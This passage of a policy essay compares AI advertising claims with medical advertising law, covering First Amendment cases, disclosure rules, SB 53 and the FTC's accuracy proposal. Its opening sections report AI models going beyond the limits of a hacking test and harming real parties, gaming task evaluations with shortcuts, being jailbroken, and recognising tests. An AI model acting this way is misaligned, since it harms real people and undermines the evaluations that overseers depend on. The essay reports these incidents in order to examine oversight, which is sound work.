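Outside testers have already found serious problems that developers then had to acknowledge. In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off and with access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one run it tried to plant malicious code through a real software developer. AISI published a report the following month. By September Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low," citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The FTC would hope to get this sort of correction from a substantiation inquiry, but this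 one came much faster.

Testers have also lowered capability estimates. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes through shortcuts, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about six hours. AISI found a single attack method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* notes that developers use such findings to strengthen their safeguards.

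Test awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's inquiry into the July incident, found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even if the model seems to think the setting is simulated.

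A clean result is harder to interpret because the model may have recognized the test. Newer Anthropic models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had a similar difficulty with GPT-5.5. It gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose by suggesting that high scores could block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. Testers may also be losing the ability to see such signs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in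 AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Outside testers also often depend on the company they are checking. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had 10 business days of access to test the model itself. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but a developer that advertised the same work as "fully independent" would be leaving them out, and the FTC's complaint about Evolv included a similar omission.

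Developers make modest claims for the methods. OpenAI's playbook is not meant to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

Outside testing can therefore justify a warning, a delay or a fix, but not an advertisement that a model is safe. A phrase such as "safety-tested by independent experts" would be especially risky, because many readers would assume that the model had passed and that passing meant something definite. Hospitals gave the same impression when they described the da Vinci as "deemed safe and effective" by the FDA. A developer can avoid giving this impression by publishing what the testers found, including the failures, what access they had and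 which version they tested.

Advertising claims about safety would become easier to support if developers regularly showed that their models behave the same way in tests and in real use. OpenAI has started to track differences between the two, according to Hsu and Arnesen. Outsiders would need access to real usage data to confirm the results, and for now the companies hold that data.

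## Which tools of medical advertising law would work for AI, and would courts allow them?

A government could require AI developers to publish the details needed to check a claim, or punish them for claims that lack those details. Either rule would regulate what companies say, so it would have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts set many of the limits on such rules in cases about drugs and medical devices, and those cases help show which medical rules a legislature could copy for AI.

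### When the government stops a company from speaking

Courts protect advertising and other commercial speech less than political speech. The main test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. Under this test, the government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns something illegal. To restrict other commercial speech, it must show that it has a substantial interest, that its rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is not more extensive than necessary.

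The appeals court in the pomegranate juice case applied both parts of this test. It denied protection to POM's deceptive advertisements, but it rejected the FTC's blanket requirement of two trials because the agency had not shown that so much was necessary.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court made truthful drug marketing harder to restrict. Pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred this use of the records without the doctor's consent, partly because the visits led doctors to prescribe expensive brands. The Court struck the law down 6–3 because, in its view, Vermont had singled out marketers for what they wanted to say, while researchers could still use the same records. Justice Breyer, dissenting, warned that the majority's reasoning could endanger ordinary regulation, including the FDA's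 control over what drug companies say.

A year later a federal appeals court in New York applied *Sorrell* to off-label promotion. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a drug the FDA had approved for certain symptoms of the sleep disorder narcolepsy. In a conversation that investigators recorded, he told a doctor about unapproved uses such as fibromyalgia, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. The court overturned the conviction 2–1 in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem for those uses, so the majority held that the government could not prosecute a company or its sales staff simply for promoting them. The dissenting judge argued that Caronia's words were evidence of what the seller intended the drug for, and that courts routinely use speech to prove intent.

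*Amarin v. FDA* (2015) went further because the company sued before the FDA had punished it. Amarin sold Vascepa, a fish-oil drug approved for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a blood fat. A trial showed that it also lowered moderately high levels, but the FDA refused to approve that use because it doubted that lowering them would prevent heart attacks. A federal judge in New York ruled that Amarin could tell doctors about the trial as long as what it said was truthful and not misleading, and he reviewed the company's proposed statements and disclaimers one by one. A larger trial later found fewer heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vascepa, and the FDA approved a wider use in 2019. Amarin's early information had been useful to doctors, but nobody could have known that in 2015, and another company's preliminary result might not have led to a proven benefit.

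The FDA can still use a seller's words as evidence after *Caronia*. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Boston upheld the misdemeanor convictions of two former executives of Acclarent, a device maker, for distributing a sinus device for a use that the FDA had not cleared. The court accepted that prosecutors could use promotional statements as evidence of the device's intended use, much as the dissenting judge in *Caronia* had argued.

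Most uses of AI are lawful without anyone's permission, so a developer that truthfully promoted one would have a stronger case than Caronia did. To stop the promotion, an agency would have to show that it misled people.

### When the government makes a company speak

The leading case on required disclosures also involved a medical device. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. The Court held that governments may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome. This test is much easier to pass than the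 one in *Central Hudson*.

Judges disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, favors a narrow reading, under which the government can require a disclosure only in advertisements that it could otherwise ban as misleading. Most courts have read the case more broadly, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). But in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies now regularly argue that a required statement is controversial, and some win.

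Most of the recent rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the newest ruling, on two state climate laws. In Texas, a federal judge blocked a food label presented as the views of foreign regulators, according to *American Beverage Association v. Paxton*, a summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the label.

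| What the law required | What the court did |
|---|---|
| Shops had to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines | Upheld it (2019) |
| Sellers had to warn about cancer risks from the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate | Struck the warnings down because scientists disputed the risks |
| Social media companies had to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation | Blocked it (2024) |
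| Online services had to report the risks that they posed to children | Blocked it |
| AI developers had to publish summaries of their training data | Refused to block it (March 2026); the appeal continues |
| Food makers had to print a warning based on foreign regulators' views | Blocked it (February 2026) |
| Large companies had to publish the greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy | Allowed it for now (November 2026) |
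| Large companies had to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change | Found it probably unconstitutional (November 2026) |

Laws that require companies to disclose facts they already have tend to survive court challenges, while laws that require them to make a judgment tend to fail, though the pattern is imperfect. Sokhansanj and Arnold add that judges seem more wary when a required statement suggests the product is harmful.

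The training data case matters most for AI. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop California's AB 2013, which requires developers to describe in general terms where their training data came from. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, Judge Jesus Bernal reasoned that this was commercial speech because the information helps people choose between competing models. But he declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* test because the law was not correcting a misleading advertisement. He applied *Central Hudson* instead, found it too early to say whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI might still win.

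xAI (2026) has argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that forced speech should usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws survive that. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, took the state's side in a brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that large developers control nearly all the information about how their systems work. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Its ruling could affect every disclosure rule below.

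### Seven tools

Each medical tool depends on something that AI may not have.

| Medical tool | What it depends on | Closest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewed label | A stated purpose, and an agency that has checked the evidence for it | The system card, which the developer writes and no agency reviews |
| Claims that decide a product's legal status | A law that makes some uses subject to permission | Chatbots that become medical devices if their makers sell them for diagnosis |
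| Risks stated beside benefits | Known risks, preferably with numbers | General notices such as "AI can make mistakes" |
| Evidence held before the claim | A claim specific enough to test | The FTC's AI washing cases |
| Review before publication | Few enough claims for officials to read | None |
| Reports of harm and warnings to purchasers | Someone who notices the harm and knows whom to tell | SB 53's incident reports, for extreme dangers only |
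| Corrective notices | A finding that an earlier claim was deceptive | The email that Workado had to send its customers |

An agency could not review a label that reads "anything a user might ask." It could review particular uses, as the FDA does for mammography software, or hold developers to lists they write themselves, such as the intended uses in their SB 53 reports. The second approach would require no new speech from developers.

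A rule about what a system card must contain would go further. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), think a tailored requirement could survive in court if the card worked like a nutrition label. They also suggest publishing system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. This text already exists, so publishing it would not force a developer to take a position. The groups consider benchmarks too unreliable to require for now, and the flaws in SWE-bench Verified support that view. A requirement to state the version tested, the date and the number of attempts has a much better chance in court than a requirement to declare whether the model is safe.

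Claims can decide a product's legal status only where some law treats one use differently from another. The European Union's AI Act, for example, judges a system's intended purpose partly from the provider's promotional material, and that purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk. An American version could subject a chatbot to the rules for therapists if its maker sells it as a therapist. Developers could avoid this by choosing vaguer words, as makers of wellness wristbands do. The rule would also be vulnerable under *Caronia* if it punished truthful promotion of a lawful use. It would be safer to regulate the service itself and use advertising only as evidence of what the company was offering, as prosecutors did in the Acclarent case.

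Fair balance is harder to apply to AI than to drugs, because drug companies can copy their risk statements from clinical trials, while AI developers often have no comparable figures. A general warning would be easy to write but would teach people little, whereas the Drug Facts Box worked because it gave numbers. A better rule would apply only when a company advertises a number. A company that claimed its AI-text detector was 98% accurate, for example, would also have to state how often it flagged human writing as AI-generated. Such a rule would have a good chance of surviving in court even on the narrow reading of *Zauderer*, because the accuracy figure can mislead without the false positive rate. A rule requiring every AI advertisement to warn of risks to society would probably fail, since experts disagree about those risks.

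The requirement to have evidence before making a claim transfers best to AI. It already applies there and needs neither a label nor a license. Even some critics of the FTC's newer ideas support it. Sayyed, a former FTC official, wrote in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that ordinary deception law covers specific, checkable claims about AI without modification. The three digital rights groups would also accept benchmarks as support for claims that developers choose to make.

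Courts limit how much evidence an agency may demand. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), a federal appeals court told the FDA to consider disclaimers before banning supplement health claims that rested on inconclusive evidence. A developer that ran a small test honestly should therefore be able to advertise it as a small test. An agency that required a particular benchmark would have to justify that choice, as the FTC failed to do when it required two trials.

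Mandatory review before publication is the least promising tool. The FDA checks promotion in advance for drugs with accelerated approval, a small group of products with a defined set of uses. AI developers make claims every day in blog posts, product pages and interviews, and no agency has the staff to read them all first. The Supreme Court suggested in *Central Hudson* that its usual limits on advance restraints may not apply to advertising, so a narrow scheme might be allowed. But a court would ask why punishing false claims afterwards was not enough. Voluntary review avoids that problem. When the FDA settled with Amarin in 2016, it agreed to review up to two of the company's proposed off-label communications a year. The FTC could offer developers something similar for their most consequential claims, such as an advertised error rate for medical questions.

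Harm reports would fill the largest gap. California collects reports of catastrophic incidents, but nobody runs an equivalent of the FDA's device database for everyday harm from chatbots. Such a database would share the FDA database's weaknesses, since companies cannot report harm they never hear about. Requiring reports also raises a free speech problem. When the Ninth Circuit blocked the law on risks to children, it objected that businesses had to give opinions about harmful content. A chatbot's answers are content too, so a rule requiring developers to say how harmful those answers were could draw the same objection. A rule requiring them to report known events, such as a user's hospitalization after following a chatbot's advice, would be easier to defend.

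Warnings to purchasers raise fewer constitutional problems because they accompany a sale. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, the hospital had a right to the manufacturer's warnings because it decided which surgeons could use the surgical robot. A company that builds a product on someone else's model similarly decides who can use it and with what safeguards, so it needs to know which uses the developer tested and where the model failed.

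Corrective notices fit the First Amendment well because they respond to deception in a case the government has already won or settled. Their wording can still go too far. When an appeals court upheld the order against Listerine, it removed the phrase "contrary to prior advertising" because the plain correction was enough. In 2015 another panel rejected a rule that would have made companies describe some products as not free of minerals from war zones, saying it forced a company "to publicly condemn itself." A notice to a detector's customers should therefore give the corrected accuracy and need not include an apology. An AI notice would reach more of the right people than the corrective Listerine advertisements did, since software companies usually have their customers' email addresses.

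### Would SB 53 make companies say less?

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. One objection is that this encourages silence. A researcher who discusses a model's dangers on a podcast might say something the attorney general later calls misleading, and can avoid that risk by declining the invitation.

Developers cannot stay silent altogether, because the same law makes them publish reports, and large developers must also publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. These are the most important documents, but companies may still decide to say nothing in podcasts, blog posts and interviews, where staff are sometimes franker than in a document that lawyers have edited. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this danger, although a cautious lawyer might advise silence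 anyway.

The reply also depends on the courts upholding the publication duty, which the November climate ruling makes less certain. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) reported that the judges had probed the distinction between standardized factual data and narratives that depend on a company's judgment. They then let California collect emissions figures but not climate risk reports, which the law required from companies with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 uses the same threshold for its strictest duties.

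A developer's summary of catastrophic risk looks more like the climate risk report than the emissions figure, because it predicts rare events with methods that experts dispute. California could answer that the summary concerns a product the company is selling, while a climate report concerns the company's own finances. The framework may be easier to defend, because the Ninth Circuit suggested in the social media case that a law could require companies to publish their existing policies. SB 53 goes somewhat further by specifying which topics the policy must cover. The list of intended uses should be the easiest part to defend.

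The ban on false statements has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is strong when a developer talks to customers, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It is weaker for an executive's essay about the future of AI, which a court might treat as public debate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about receiving military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that speech does not lose all protection just because it is false. If a court struck down the duty to publish risk summaries but kept the ban on false statements, developers could lawfully say nothing about their risk assessments, which would make the objection about silence much stronger.

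### The dispute over the FTC's proposal

The FTC's July 2026 proposal treats hidden steering of a model's answers as deception, on the ordinary principle that buyers should know if a product has an undisclosed aim. If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to favor one drug company's products, most people would call that deceptive, and few would think the First Amendment protected it. The FTC applies the principle to companies that distort answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives," which it says may contradict what they told customers.

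The FTC has some support. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national security think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical decisions. Sayyed agrees that a company's motive does not matter in deception law, that fine print cannot correct a misleading impression, and that the FTC was right to distinguish invented answers from deliberate steering.

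He objects to how the agency finds a promise of faithful answers in the companies' marketing. When an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement, the FTC normally needs evidence, such as surveys, that consumers understood it that way. The proposal instead derives a single promise for the whole industry from different companies' slogans, including "Meet your thinking partner," which is probably puffery. The digital rights groups point out that the companies do not promise the same thing. xAI calls its chatbot "truth-seeking," while Anthropic calls its own "safe, accurate, and secure." Someone who chose Anthropic's chatbot might expect it to refuse some requests.

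Their larger objection is that, under the proposal, the FTC would have to decide whether the answers themselves were distorted. In the Workado and DoNotPay cases, it compared a company's claim about a product with the product's performance. The groups liken the proposal to having an agency decide whether a newspaper that promises the truth has let its politics shape its reporting. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), a Techdirt opinion article by Keith Fentonmiller, recounts that in 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. The agency seems less reluctant now. According to the Cato Institute, it warned Apple News in February 2026 that its selection of stories could deceive users.

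The proposal's examples make this problem worse. They concern aims such as "equity," while a footnote exempts some refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. But a model that refuses a request for safety reasons also steers the user away from what they wanted. The FTC has not shown that consumers expect one kind of steering and not the other, though the exemption may be sensible policy. A rule that treats aims differently according to their politics risks strict scrutiny.

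An agency could draw on the work of law professor Peter Salib, who argues that an AI's output is not any protected speaker's speech and that rules regulating it should therefore face a less demanding test. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display, but Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would hold if an AI made the choices. Even if Salib is right, the First Amendment could still give some protection to developers' decisions about how to train a model and to users' interest in its answers, and the government would have trouble justifying a rule aimed at particular viewpoints.

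Disclosure would not solve the problem as easily as the FTC suggests. The agency can require a company to state a fact about its product, but it probably cannot make the company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy. Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot marketed as both Catholic in outlook and truthful. Its makers see no conflict between the two, and an FTC lawyer would be badly placed to tell them otherwise.

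The R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, shares the FTC's worry about state laws in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), citing a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills nationwide. But it opposes the part of the FTC's plan that it calls "algorithmic speech policing" and wants Congress to set national rules. TechFreedom (2026), another policy group, complained that the FTC's draft did not explain how the First Amendment could allow the policy at all.

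The FTC could keep the useful part of the proposal by limiting it to statements that someone can check. Sayyed suggests asking whether a system followed a constraint its developer announced, consulted the sources it named, or avoided the data it said it would avoid. A hidden payment to recommend a product would also be easy to describe factually. The FTC could pursue all of these cases without deciding which answer about history or marriage was best.

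### An FDA for AI?

Some scholars think that policing claims is not enough and that an agency should approve AI systems before sale. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by their complexity and potential for harm, set standards, and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until tests showed they were safe and effective. He argued that lawsuits work badly when nobody can easily predict or explain what a system does. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that he favored licensing the most capable models.

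The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, emphasized in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's power to keep a product off the market also makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. The da Vinci case supports this point, since the FDA did not demand long-term cancer results before clearing the device and doctors waited many years for them.

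Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which companies must run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They found several places where it fits the most advanced AI models poorly:

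- A drug is a fixed molecule, while developers and their customers keep changing a model.
- Regulators can estimate the chance of a drug's side effects, but may not be able to list the ways a model could cause harm.
- A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while harm from AI can spread to others.
- Many companies share responsibility for a finished AI product.

Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators could first learn from milder rules and better testing methods, though they did not rule out approval. Later evidence also supports starting there, because an agency could not approve anything without test results it trusted, and models that recognize tests make such results hard to get.

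Another difficulty is that an agency requiring trials as long as the Swedish mammography trial would be approving models that nobody still used. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing and other policies that limit who can build powerful AI, because these would concentrate control in a few companies and create single points of failure. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. Approval would also cost a newcomer a larger share of its revenue than it would cost an established company like OpenAI.

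A licensing law for models would face a constitutional challenge that drug approval never has, because the FDA can keep a pill off the market without restricting anyone's speech. If courts accept the digital rights groups' view that a model's design and answers are expression, requiring permission before release would look like requiring a license to publish. If they accept Salib's view, the state would have much more room to regulate, particularly through rules about narrow abilities such as helping someone make a weapon.

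Approval would not guarantee honest advertising either. The FDA reviewed the da Vinci before sale, and hospitals still promised benefits that nobody had shown. A safety license for a chatbot would not show that it writes contracts as well as a lawyer, so the FTC would still have to ask for evidence. Requiring approval only for defined uses, such as reading scans, and applying evidence rules to everything else would keep the part of the medical model that has worked for AI so far.

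### When a reseller repeats the claim

The hospital websites show what happens when responsibility for a claim is split. Neither federal agency publicly challenged Intuitive or the hospitals over the promises. In Makary's sample, about 120 of the 164 hospital sites that described robotic surgery used the company's images or text, so a single inquiry to Intuitive could have dealt with much of the material.

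AI products often pass through similar hands, and existing law already assigns a good deal of the responsibility.

| What happened | The reseller | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller repeats a claim that the developer cannot support | Needs its own reasonable basis, and should have asked for proof | Answers for its own claim and for any sales copy it supplied |
| The reseller exaggerates an accurate claim | Answers for the exaggeration | Is probably not liable unless it helped or knew |
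| The reseller applies an accurate test result to a different use, as Workado did | Answers for the new claim | Is probably not liable if it described the test's limits |
| The reseller is a nonprofit or a public body | May be outside the FTC's reach, which leaves state law | Still answers for what it wrote |

The FTC's case against the two firms that supplied Cox's sales pitches shows that it can pursue the supplier of a deceptive claim. This would be harder if a developer published a careful report and a reseller copied only the best number, because the developer would have told the truth and the reseller might sincerely believe that the number applied to its product.

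A useful rule would require any developer that gives business customers a performance figure for their advertising to also give them the version tested, the kind of task, the error rates and the uses it did not test. The rule would apply only to developers that supply a figure, and would cover facts they already have about a product they are selling, so it has a good chance of surviving review under *Zauderer* and some chance even under *Central Hudson*. It would also help a regulator assign blame, because a reseller that left out limits it had received could not claim ignorance, and a developer that never sent them would have to explain why.
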